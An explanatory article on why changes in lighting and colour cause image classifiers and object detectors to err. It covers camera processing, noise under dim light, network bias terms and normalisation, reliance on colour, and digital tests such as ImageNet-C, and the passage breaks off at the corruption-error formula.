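# How changes in colour and lighting cause errors in image classifiers and object detectors

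## How light becomes pixel values

An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, such as "bee" or "fire engine". An object detector draws a box round each object it finds and labels each box. Nearly all classifiers and detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable settings. Training adjusts these settings until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of photographs. Emergency services run detectors over drone footage to look for missing people, and site managers use them to keep track of workers and machinery. A network that recognises an object at noon can misname or miss the same object at dusk, under a yellow lamp or against a low sun. The cause is called lighting shift, which is a difference between training and test images in the amount, direction, distribution or colour of the light.

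The input to an image classifier or object detector is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. The camera processes the light heavily before storing these numbers. That processing determines how a change in lighting alters the numbers and whether a later correction can remove the effect.

### From the scene to the sensor

Each pixel value starts as a product of three quantities. Afifi (2021), in *Image Color Correction, Enhancement, and Editing*, writes it, for colour channel c at position x, as

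$$I_c(x) = \int \rho(x,\lambda)\, R(x,\lambda)\, S_c(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

Here λ is the wavelength, ρ the amount of light of that wavelength falling on the surface, R the share of that light the surface reflects, and S the sensitivity of the sensor's red, green or blue channel. The integral sums the product of ρ, R and S over the visible range, roughly 380 to 780 nanometres. If one even light covers the scene, the integral is often simplified to reflectance times light in each channel: $I_c = R_c \times \ell_c$.

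Even the short form shows why the effect of light is hard to separate from that of the surface. A card that reflects 80 per cent of the light gives a value of 0.2 when the lamp runs at a quarter of its strength, and so does a card that reflects 20 per cent under the full lamp, so the card can't be identified from the pixel value alone. Colour is ambiguous in the same way. Afifi notes that infinitely many combinations of surface colours and overall tint fit any one image. Summing over wavelength discards more information. Two materials with different reflection spectra can produce the same three numbers under one lamp and different numbers under another, so changing the bulb can make the visible boundary between them disappear.

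The equation describes matt surfaces. A fuller version in the same thesis adds a term for shine, and multiplies the matt and shiny terms by factors that depend on the viewing angle, the direction of the light and the tilt of the surface. When the lamp moves, those factors change at every point of a curved object. Its shading, highlights and shadows move, even if the total amount of light stays the same.

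### From the sensor to the file

*Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps between the sensor and the finished photograph. Manufacturers vary the order and keep many details secret, but the main steps are much the same.

The first step is exposure, the amount of light the camera records. Photographers measure it in stops, where one stop is a doubling or a halving. The lens opening and the shutter time determine how many photons (particles of light) reach each pixel, where they free electrons. An electronic gain, the ISO setting, then multiplies the resulting signal. In most cameras, auto-exposure adjusts these controls to make the picture look right to a person.

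A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons. Once it reaches that limit, extra light no longer raises its value. This is one form of clipping, the loss of detail where values reach the top or bottom of their range. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) puts the dynamic range of an ordinary camera at about 60 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, or ten stops. A scene with an excavator in front of a low sun can exceed that range. The sky then clips while the excavator stays close to black, and no single exposure records both well.

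Noise enters at the same stage. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies between exposures even under steady light. If the average count is N, the typical deviation is √N. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes this photon noise as a limit that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid. The electronics add read noise, whose typical size is a roughly fixed number of electrons each time the camera reads a pixel.

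Each pixel sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, so the camera estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. It then applies white balance, which multiplies each colour channel by a gain so that a white surface looks white under the light of the scene. For example, a sensor might record a white sheet as three equal values in daylight, but as 0.6 red, 0.4 green and 0.2 blue under a household bulb. Gains of 0.67, 1 and 2 bring all three values to 0.4, which makes the sheet neutral. Without them, it would look orange. A tint like this across the whole image is called a colour cast. It can come from coloured light that the camera leaves uncorrected, or from a wrong white-balance setting under ordinary light.

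Up to this point the values are linear, so twice the light gives twice the value. Human vision is more sensitive to differences among dark tones than among light ones, so the camera applies a tone curve that assigns more of the available values to dark tones. The curve in sRGB, the usual colour standard for photographs, approximately raises the linear value to the power 1/2.2. Afifi warns that virtually no camera applies this curve alone. Manufacturers add their own contrast curves and colour tables, with separate settings for portraits or landscapes. Delbracio and colleagues report that some manufacturers sell the same camera with more vivid colours in some regions than in others.

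Finally, the camera stores the image. A raw sensor value has 10 to 14 bits (1,024 to 16,384 levels), but the stored value usually has 8 bits (256 levels). This step clips any values that the earlier gains pushed above the maximum, and JPEG compression usually removes some fine detail.

### A loss of 4.47 stops, worked through

In *AegisBench*, a test of detectors for aerial search and rescue, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) darken photographs by undoing the tone curve, scaling the linear values down, shifting the colour slightly towards blue, adding noise and then reapplying the curve. Their strongest setting multiplies the light by 0.045, a loss of log₂(1/0.045) ≈ 4.47 stops, which they compare to a dim dusk exposure, not to darkness.

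Take a pixel with a stored value of 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and leave the noise and the blue shift aside. Its linear value is 0.50^2.2, or 0.218. Multiplied by 0.045 this becomes 0.0098, and raising that to the power 1/2.2 gives a new stored value of about 0.12. On the 8-bit scale the pixel has gone from 128 to 31. The light fell to one part in 22, the stored number only to about a quarter. (The exact sRGB curve, which has a straight stretch near black, gives about 0.10.)

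A "50 per cent brightness" test can mean two different things, depending on whether the tester halved the linear values or the stored ones. By the same arithmetic, halving the linear values is a loss of one stop and leaves 73 per cent of the stored value, while halving the stored values corresponds to a loss of 2.2 stops.

Noise needs its own calculation. A bright pixel that collects 10,000 photons has photon noise of 100, and so a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. After the loss it collects 450 photons with noise of about 21, and the ratio is about 21. Darker surfaces start from fewer photons and fare worse. Feng and Zhou simulate a camera whose pixels hold 10,000 electrons and have read noise of 5 electrons. With those figures the ratio is N/√(N + 25), which gives:

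| Surface | Electrons at normal exposure | Signal-to-noise ratio | Electrons after losing 4.47 stops | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, just below clipping | 10,000 | 100 | 450 | 21 |
| Reflecting a tenth as much | 1,000 | 31 | 45 | 5.4 |
| Reflecting a hundredth as much | 100 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, the noise is larger than the signal. Averaging over many pixels can still reveal a large dark shape, but a small one may cover too few pixels for this to work.

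A real camera often wouldn't produce such a dark picture, because auto-exposure compensates. Raising the gain after the light has reached the sensor multiplies signal and photon noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. A longer shutter time collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. Feng and Zhou's simulated camera can raise its gain by a factor of up to 16 (four stops), and its picture darkens only once the gain reaches that limit. "Low light" in a test report may therefore refer to a dark image or to one of normal brightness that is grainy or blurred, and a claim of robustness to low light means little unless we know which kind was tested.

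### The kinds of change, and which can be undone

Real scenes combine several changes in colour and lighting at once. Tests usually separate them, which matters because some changes preserve more of the original image than others.

| Change | Effect on the pixel values | Recovery from the stored image |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | All values rise or fall together | Good, apart from clipping, rounding and noise |
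| Global contrast | Values spread away from their mean or crowd towards it | Good, with the same exceptions |
| Contrast between object and surroundings | The object's values move towards or away from those beside it | Possible while the difference still exceeds the noise |
| Gradient or shadow across the object | One surface takes on a range of values | Needs an estimate of the light at every point, and several estimates fit |
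| Hue | Colours move round the colour wheel, for instance from red towards yellow | Good if the shift is uniform and known |
| Saturation | Colours move towards or away from grey | Good, unless they reach grey |
| Colour cast | The three channels change by different factors | Good from raw data, approximate from a finished photograph |
| Noise that comes with darkness | Neighbouring pixels differ at random | Partial: smoothing removes fine detail along with the noise |

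Camera engineers also call a pixel at its ceiling "saturated". That is clipping, and has nothing to do with the saturation of a colour.

An image can have high global contrast even when an object in it has little contrast with its surroundings. A person in a white coat on snow barely stands out, even if black trees elsewhere give the picture a wide spread of values. Global contrast also does not predict how hard detection will be. The strongest smoke and dust simulations in Vinaykumar and Kamasani had almost identical global contrast on a sample of images, yet one detector found 39 per cent of the people through smoke and 6 per cent through dust. The two simulations differ in colour, grain and how evenly the haze is spread, and the experiment does not isolate which of these matters.

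A hue slider rotates every colour by the same angle, whereas a coloured lamp multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different factors. A white wall therefore takes on the lamp's full tint, while a surface that reflects only red just gets brighter or darker.

A colour cast is hard to remove from a finished photograph because of the processing that follows white balance. Colour conversion mixes the three channels, and the manufacturers' tables treat different colours differently. If a power curve were the only later step, removal would be easy, because a gain of g before the curve equals a gain of g^(1/2.2) after it. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, found one gain per channel inadequate on finished photographs and used a fitted polynomial correction instead. Raw data avoids this problem because white balance then acts on linear values.

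A tone curve that always rises can be reversed, but clipping turns every value above the ceiling into the same number, so the original value can't be recovered from that number. *Single-Image HDR Reconstruction by Learning to Reverse the Camera Pipeline* (2020) trains networks to reverse the camera's steps and uses the name "hallucination" for the one that fills in clipped areas.

The detail such a network supplies there is a plausible guess. Rounding loses less information, but the loss grows as the image gets darker. After the light drops by 4.47 stops, values that used to span levels 0 to 255 span only 0 to 62. Software can stretch those 63 levels back over the full range, but this leaves gaps of about four between neighbouring levels and does not recover differences that fell within a single level.

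### What classifiers and detectors compute

Image classifiers and detectors mostly use two designs, convolutional networks and transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter multiplies a patch of neighbouring values by learned weights and adds up the results, and later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones. A transformer divides its input into pieces and updates each piece with a weighted mixture of all the others, so distant parts of the picture can affect each other directly. Many detectors combine the two designs.

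A classifier's last layer produces a score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for bee, wasp and fly become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier chooses the class with the largest number, which is called its softmax confidence. The outputs add up to one even for a completely black frame, so high confidence is not evidence that the picture was legible.

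A detector attaches a confidence to every box, and the user sets the minimum confidence for a box to count. Testers commonly accept a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. On 862 unaltered drone images showing 1,097 people, one of the detectors in Vinaykumar and Kamasani found about 964 people, a recall of 0.879, and raised 33 false alarms, giving a precision of 0.967.

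Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one figure by averaging precision over the levels of recall reached as the threshold falls. The mean of AP over classes is called mAP. In mAP50, a detection needs an overlap of at least 0.50 to count as correct. A stricter version, common in research, averages over overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, so its figures are not comparable with mAP50 figures.

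In use, nobody retunes a detector's confidence threshold every time the light changes. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore choose a threshold once on clean images, keep it fixed in every condition, and also report mAP50. If dusk lowered every confidence by the same amount and left the order of the boxes intact, recall at the fixed threshold would drop while AP stayed the same, and a lower threshold would restore the recall. If both recall and AP collapse, the detections themselves are missing.

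Any of these scores holds only for images like the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is later used on. New lighting can cause it, but so can a new camera, a new country or smaller objects, so it is hard to tell from a failure in the field alone what caused it. Part of the difference in lighting comes from how people collect photographs. As Afifi and Brown point out, people tend to discard pictures with strong colour casts. Collections gathered from the web therefore consist mostly of images with well-balanced colour, and a network trained on them has had few examples of anything else.

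## Why a change of light or colour changes a network's answer

Training mostly on pictures with well-balanced colour does little to make a network treat tinted pictures the same way, and the network's arithmetic doesn't do so by itself. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a learned constant term, which most papers call the bias. A change of light alters the inputs but not the constant term.

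### A toy unit

Take a unit that compares the brightness of an object with that of its background:

$$\text{score} = 4 \times (\text{object} - \text{background}) - 1$$

A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. Both brightnesses are linear values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the score without the constant −1.

| Change | Object | Background | Score | Score without the −1 |
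|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Exposure halved | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 added everywhere | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 added everywhere, clipped at 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Brighter background | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shadow on the object alone | 0.15 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Halving the exposure shrinks the difference from 0.4 to 0.2, but the unit still subtracts 1. The answer flips once the light drops below 62.5 per cent of its original level, a loss of about two thirds of a stop. If 0.6 and 0.2 were values stored after a tone curve of power 1/2.2, the flip would take a loss of about 1.5 stops. Adding 0.1 everywhere, as a thin haze might, does not change the difference. Adding 0.6 pushes the object above the maximum pixel value, and clipping halves the difference.

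Too little light, too much light and a paler wall behind the object all produce the same result, −0.2, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show which of them caused it. The remedies conflict, because brightening the picture would help if there was too little light but do further damage if there was too much.

Without the constant, halving the exposure no longer flips the answer. A shadow on the object alone still flips it, because it reverses which of the two is brighter. A colour cast has a similar effect on a unit that compares colours. Suppose the two inputs are the red and green values of one surface, again 0.6 and 0.2. A lamp that supplies two thirds as much red lowers the red value to 0.4 and the score to −0.2, which flips the answer. With no constant, the answer would flip only when red fell below green.

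Real networks chain many such units. Between layers, most convolutional networks apply the ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit whose score drops from 0.6 to −0.2 contributes nothing to the next layer. Because this happens to only some units, later layers receive a different pattern, not just a weaker one.

### Dimming a network without constants

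The last column of the table generalises to whole networks. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, proved that a ReLU network without constant terms keeps its top class when someone multiplies the whole image by any positive number s. The proof goes layer by layer. A convolution without a constant is a weighted sum, so its output also grows or shrinks by the factor s. ReLU preserves the factor, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. So does pooling, which takes the maximum or the average of neighbouring values. By the last layer every class score carries the same factor:

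$$O(sX) = s\,O(X)$$

where X is the image and O(X) the list of class scores. Multiplying all scores by one positive number leaves their order intact.

The scores here are equivariant, which means that they change predictably to match the dimming of the image. The top class is invariant, which means that it stays the same. Before this proof, *Convolutional networks and learning invariant to homogeneous multiplicative scalings* (2015) had already combined a network whose output scales with its input and a final stage whose answer does not depend on the scale.

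Softmax confidence does change with brightness. In the earlier example of bee, wasp and fly, halving the brightness changes the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0, and lowers the confidence in "bee" from 0.67 to 0.51. At a tenth of the brightness it is 0.37, barely above the 0.33 for "wasp". A detector that behaved like this could discard a correctly labelled box if its confidence threshold was chosen on clean images and left unchanged.

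Geng and colleagues trained pairs of networks with identical settings, one with constants and one without, then multiplied the pixel values of the test images by smaller and smaller factors. They call this lowering the contrast, but "dimming" is a better term because every value moves towards black. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images and network | Factor 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Without constants, at every factor |
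|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), fully connected | 88.1 | 87.1 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 88.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), convolutional | 89.1 | 67.1 | 24.2 | 12.5 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes), ResNet-18 | 67.6 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet (web photographs, 1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 21.8 | 73.8 |

If the factor applies to stored values, 0.25 corresponds to a loss of about 4.4 stops, close to the dusk setting of Vinaykumar and Kamasani. At that factor, the ImageNet network with constants loses almost nine points and the CIFAR-100 network with constants loses almost 48, so the harm the constants do varies widely between networks. Removing them lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by about a point and a half. Training on dimmed copies brought the networks with constants roughly level with those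 without them for factors down to 0.01, but they still failed at 0.001. These networks date from 2022 or earlier, and there appears to be no published repeat of the test on current classifiers.

A completely black image shows what a network's constants contribute, because every weighted sum of the pixels is zero. Given such an image, a network without constants assigns equal confidence to all classes, but the ordinary models that Geng and colleagues tried all favoured particular classes, a vision transformer most heavily. As a picture darkens, an ordinary network's answer therefore moves towards the one its constants produce on their own.

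The proof covers only multiplication of the numbers that enter the first layer. It still holds after a pure power curve, which turns a gain in the light into another gain in the stored values. A manufacturer's contrast curve, rounding and noise all break it to some degree, and clipping breaks it completely. *Equivariance-based self-supervised learning for audio signal recovery from clipped measurements* (2024) makes the same point for sound, where a network without constants scales with its input but the clipping stage and the network together do not. If the toy picture becomes five times brighter, object and background both end at 1, so even the unit without a constant has no difference left to measure.

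Standard preparation of the input can also undo the guarantee. Before pixel values reach an image network, software usually subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation, both measured on training images. For red, the commonly used ImageNet values are 0.485 and 0.229. Red values of 0.6 and 0.2 then become 0.50 and −1.24. Halving the original values before this step gives −0.81 and −1.68, which is not half of the first pair. The subtraction adds a constant before the first layer, even if no layer contains one. Filters whose weights for each colour add up to zero cancel this constant, because they measure only differences within that colour.

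### Normalisation between layers

Many networks also normalise values between layers, and the method makes a large difference to a dimmed image. The usual formula is

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where z is a unit's output, μ a mean, σ a standard deviation, γ and β learned numbers, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The methods differ in where they get μ and σ.

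During training, batch normalisation computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over all the images in the current batch, and keeps a running average of both. In use, it applies those stored averages to each new image (*TaskNorm*, 2020). Instance normalisation computes μ and σ for each channel from a single image. It works the same way in training and in use (*PSDNorm*, 2025). Layer normalisation also treats each input separately, but uses one μ and one σ for all the units in a layer.

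Suppose a channel produces 1 and 3 at two places in a typical picture, and the stored mean and standard deviation are 2 and 1. Leaving out γ, β and ε, batch normalisation gives −1 and +1, which ReLU turns into 0 and 1. If the light is halved, the channel produces 0.5 and 1.5. Batch normalisation still uses the stored figures, so it gives −1.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns both into 0, which removes the feature. Instance normalisation computes a new mean of 1 and a new standard deviation of 0.5, so its output is still −1 and +1.

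The stored mean thus acts as another constant term, so Geng and colleagues could not use standard batch normalisation in their ResNets. Li and colleagues found that recomputing the stored statistics on images from the new setting can reduce the mismatch, as *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) reports.

Colour casts are harder to cancel than dimming. A lamp that emits little red light changes the ratio between outputs that depend on red and outputs that depend on blue. Layer normalisation divides both by the same number, so the changed ratio remains. Instance normalisation gives each channel its own divisor, so it can remove separate gains on red, green and blue if it acts directly on those three channels. Deeper in the network, each channel mixes all three colours, so the correction is only approximate.

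The same operation also discards real differences. *Vision Transformers for Single Image Dehazing* (2022) links the mean and deviation that layer normalisation removes to the brightness and contrast of patches. When very small networks were trained to reproduce a single picture, layer normalisation caused the reproduction to break up into visible blocks. A classifier may not need the lost information, but some tasks require the network to output the correct brightness.

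Layer normalisation may also help for a reason unrelated to this cancellation. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, adding a random constant to all the pixels of each picture in both training and testing. Layer normalisation improved accuracy, and the benefit grew with the range of the constants. Eyono and colleagues then built networks that learned to centre and scale their own outputs instead of using layer normalisation. These networks produced outputs that were centred and scaled as intended, but they were less accurate than the networks with layer normalisation. Their accuracy caught up when the researchers also normalised the error signals that adjust the weights during training, and subtracting the mean from those signals was enough. The benefit in this experiment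 therefore came from better learning on pictures of varied brightness. The experiment gives no evidence that layer normalisation protects a network from brightness levels absent from its training.

### Patches in a transformer

Dimming an image affects transformers, even though they usually rely on layer normalisation, because of the order of their processing steps. *Dual PatchNorm* (2023) describes the first step, patch embedding, in which the network cuts the image into square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by one shared table of weights. This produces a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. The network then adds to each token a position vector, which encodes where the patch lies in the picture.

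The position vector added to each patch's token does not shrink as the light dims. In a dark picture, after the usual subtraction of the mean, every patch has values close to those of black, with only small differences between patches. If those differences contributed four times as much to the tokens as the position vectors did at the original brightness, the two contribute equally at a quarter of that brightness. Later layer normalisation rescales the sum of content and position, so it cannot restore the balance between them.

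*Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) applies layer normalisation to the patches before the embedding, and reports that this keeps the effect of the position vectors consistent as contrast varies. The paper also conjectures that raising contrast will expose a vision transformer's weakness more clearly than raising brightness, because raising brightness soon clips the light areas and the change is then no longer a simple scaling.

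### The surroundings of the object

In the toy unit, a paler background changed the answer although the object's own pixels stayed the same. People experience a similar effect when a grey square looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, tested vision models for this effect. They generated images with a rectangle on each side and a background that was brighter on one side than the other. They then trained several models, including a ResNet and a vision transformer, to classify which rectangle was darker or whether the two were the same.

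The models were trained on 6,000 pictures that contained no illusions. They were right on more than 95 per cent of 1,000 new pictures of the same kind, but less accurate on 1,000 illusion pictures, where the background misleads the eye. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures rose quickly during training, while accuracy on the illusion pictures fluctuated a great deal.

The surroundings can therefore affect a network's output even when the task concerns only the object's brightness. The experiment doesn't test whether they also cause wrong labels, because none of the models had to name anything. A classifier could misjudge how dark a mug is and still label it a mug.

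The choice of training pictures may also explain part of the drop. In pictures without an illusion, contrast with the background often suggests the same answer as the pixel values, so a network can score well by learning a mixture of the two. Another result from Mao and colleagues fits this explanation. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, answered in line with the pixel values on 35 per cent of contrast illusions, and on 84 per cent after training that included illusions. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and no newer run of the rectangle test seems to exist.

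For recognition, it matters more whether a network can still tell the object from its background. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this in 25 vision transformers with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values while the network's own weights stay fixed. The experimenters trained the probe to mark patches of ordinary photographs as object or background, then tested it after filling each region with a random texture or a random colour.

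For several models the probe lost no accuracy, so the separation must depend largely on shape. It lost substantial accuracy on most of the models trained to name objects, and random colours did more harm there than random textures. Unlike coloured light, a flat fill also erases shading and fine detail. The result is a reason to check these classifiers under coloured light, but it doesn't indicate how much accuracy they would lose.

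### Colour as a cue

Classifiers rely on colour far more for some classes than for others. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, converted the ImageNet validation pictures to greyscale and classified them again with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. Accuracy fell by 60 points for fruit, 43 for vegetables and 67 for prepared dishes. It did not fall for electronic equipment or seats, and it fell by only one point for measuring instruments and three for wheeled vehicles and structures.

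It is slightly uncertain what these figures measure. Alsallakh and colleagues define them as changes in group-level precision, the share of pictures assigned to a group that belong there. But they also call them changes in accuracy, and they explain the drop by fruit and vegetables being classified as tableware, cookware, fungi or fish. Such errors lower recall for fruit, not precision. The contrast between food and most manufactured things is large enough to hold under either measure, but "60 points" does not necessarily mean that 60 per cent of fruit pictures were newly mislabelled.

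Alsallakh and colleagues trace the pattern to the training pictures. Chairs and cars come in many colours, so training favours features that work without colour. Manufactured objects with one typical colour are affected in the same way as fruit. The score for lifeboats dropped by 84 points, tennis balls by 58, jack-o'-lanterns by 48 and lipsticks by 42, even though several of these have a distinctive shape. For strawberries, the most relevant unit in one intermediate layer responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to roughly triangular natural shapes. Greyscale and unripe strawberries did not activate the red-responsive unit, and GoogLeNet often misclassified them.

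A colour cast gives objects the wrong colour, so it can cause errors that a greyscale test, which only removes colour, can't produce. Under a strong yellow lamp, for example, a white ball may look like a tennis ball. The class-by-class greyscale figures are therefore best used to choose which classes to test under tinted light. Hue-rotation tests come closer to measuring the loss of accuracy under that light.

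Even edge detection depends on colour in a network's first layer. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that no single first-layer unit can detect edges in every combination of colours. Each unit computes one weighted sum of red, green and blue values. If a dark-to-light edge raises that sum, the same edge from light to dark lowers it, and at a red-to-green edge the changes in red and green may cancel out.

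After 1,000 training steps on small artificial patches, a single standard unit separated edges from random noise no better than chance. A two-layer network with three filters in its first layer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. Trained networks can also separate the two, but not in their earliest layers. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the best unit in the first layer was about 56 per cent accurate, and the best in the second was at most 63 per cent accurate. The best units in the third layer reached 87 to 98 per cent, depending on the angle of the edge.

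Le and Kayal then designed a first layer that measures edges regardless of colour. Each unit subtracts the patch's average in each colour channel, applies the same filter shape to all three channels and adds up the absolute values of the results. The toy unit would use |object − background| instead of the plain difference. Adding a constant to the image or swapping the light and dark sides of an edge doesn't change such a unit's response, but dimming still weakens it.

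On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shifting the colours reduced the accuracy of an ordinary VGG network from 82.8 to 61.4 per cent, a relative loss of 25.8 per cent. With the new layer of edge units, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 73.2 per cent, a relative loss of 5.6 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, edge units reduced the relative loss of a ResNet from 41 to 24 per cent, largely because they lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 52.4 to 44.1 per cent. Its accuracy on shifted images rose only from 31.0 to 33.6 per cent.

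A network trained on colour-shifted copies handled the same kind of shift better than the network with edge units, with 80.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. On photographic negatives, which were not in its training data, its accuracy was 51.3 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for the network with edge units. There appears to be no published test of these units on current networks.

### Colour in newer encoders

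In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as bananas. They converted the pictures to greyscale, evened out the brightness levels and trained linear probes to predict the typical colour from the encoder's internal values. They tested the probes only on kinds of object not used in training.

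Probes on all five encoders predicted an object's colour from greyscale images with accuracy well above the 14 per cent achieved by always choosing the most common colour. For DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, accuracy rose with model size from 41.8 to 48.0 per cent, compared with 71.1 to 80.6 per cent on the colour originals. Probes for the object's identity also lost accuracy in greyscale but still worked. So these encoders extract a good deal about an object, including its expected colour, from shape, texture and shading. That should reduce the dependence on colour seen in GoogLeNet. However, Chen and colleagues did not break down the loss of accuracy by class, and finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that a classifier built on that network uses it.

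Encoders also differ in how much better they keep the colour of an object than that of its background. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven vision transformers by training probes to predict the colours of the main object and the background in small photographs. For encoders trained to match images with text, the probes were 12 to 14 points more accurate on the object than on the background. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the gap was two points or less.

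An encoder of the second kind retains more colour information from across the whole picture, which is needed to tell a yellow lamp from a yellow object. It is not known whether any classifier built on such an encoder makes that distinction, and Igali and Shamoi did not vary the lighting. Their encoders differ in training data and size as well as training method, so they present the link between training method and colour retention only as an association.

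## Testing a classifier with digitally altered images

The easiest way to measure how often a classifier mislabels images when the light changes is to edit labelled test photographs in software, run the unchanged classifier on them and count its errors. This requires no camera, new labels or access to the network's internal values. Probes measure what an encoder retains about colour, but not how often a classifier built on it makes these errors.

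### Running the test

The tester picks one alteration for each suspected cause, such as darkening, brightening, loss of contrast or a tint, and chooses several strengths of each before looking at the results. Testing only one strength can mislead, because many networks lose almost no accuracy until the alteration reaches a certain strength, and then their accuracy drops sharply.

An edit that dims a picture by multiplication must act on the stored pixel values, before the software subtracts the channel means. Multiplying afterwards would pull the picture towards the mean colour instead of black, lowering the contrast without dimming it.

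The network's weights stay fixed throughout the test, but some published scores don't meet this condition. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) studies test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network during use, based on unlabelled incoming images. The network keeps its adjustments from one batch of altered pictures to the next, so the scores measure the network and its adaptation together. Most of the tests also use only the highest severity, so they can't show at what strength the errors begin.

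The test produces a table of accuracy for each alteration and strength, alongside the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Because each altered picture has an unaltered original, the tester can also count changed answers. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pictures go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4 points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.9 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 pictures and an accuracy near 80 per cent, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, so comparing the same pictures before and after alteration is twice as precise for the same number of pictures.

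### Brightness and contrast in ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the standard collection of altered images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 defined alterations, called corruptions, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Most are kinds of noise, blur, weather or digital damage. Two of them, brightness and contrast, change little besides the image's tones.

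The brightness corruption converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where the value V is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. It then raises V and leaves hue and saturation alone:

$$V' = \min(V + b,\ 1)$$

The contrast corruption moves every pixel towards the picture's own mean m, separately in each channel:

$$x' = m + k\,(x - m)$$

The constants usually given for the full-size pictures are:

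| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast, k | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The brightness corruption only brightens images, so a good score on it is not evidence that a classifier works in dim light. It also differs from a longer exposure, which would multiply all linear values by the same factor until they clipped. At severity 5, the corruption raises a dark coat with V = 0.1 to 0.6, six times its old value, while a face at 0.6 and a wall at 0.9 both end at 1. Because dark tones rise most, the effect looks more like a thin white veil over the image.

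Even at severity 1, the contrast corruption removes 60 per cent of the spread in pixel values. At severity 5, in a picture with a mean value of 0.4, an object at 0.6 drops to 0.41 and a background at 0.2 rises to 0.39. On the 8-bit scale, the gap between them shrinks from 102 levels to about five.

Anyone can apply the same edits to their own photographs. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a free Python package on PyPI, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the name of a corruption and a severity. Adapted versions of the code also exist. The one in the software package YAMLE accepts pictures of any size and computes motion blur differently. Testers should therefore check the constants in the copy they use, and their report should list those constants and name the version of the code. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every score on them also includes a small effect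 from the compression.

### Reading a corruption error

Papers seldom report plain accuracy on ImageNet-C. The usual figure is the corruption error, which compares the network's errors with those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E is the share of wrong answers at severity s, the corruption error for corruption c is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

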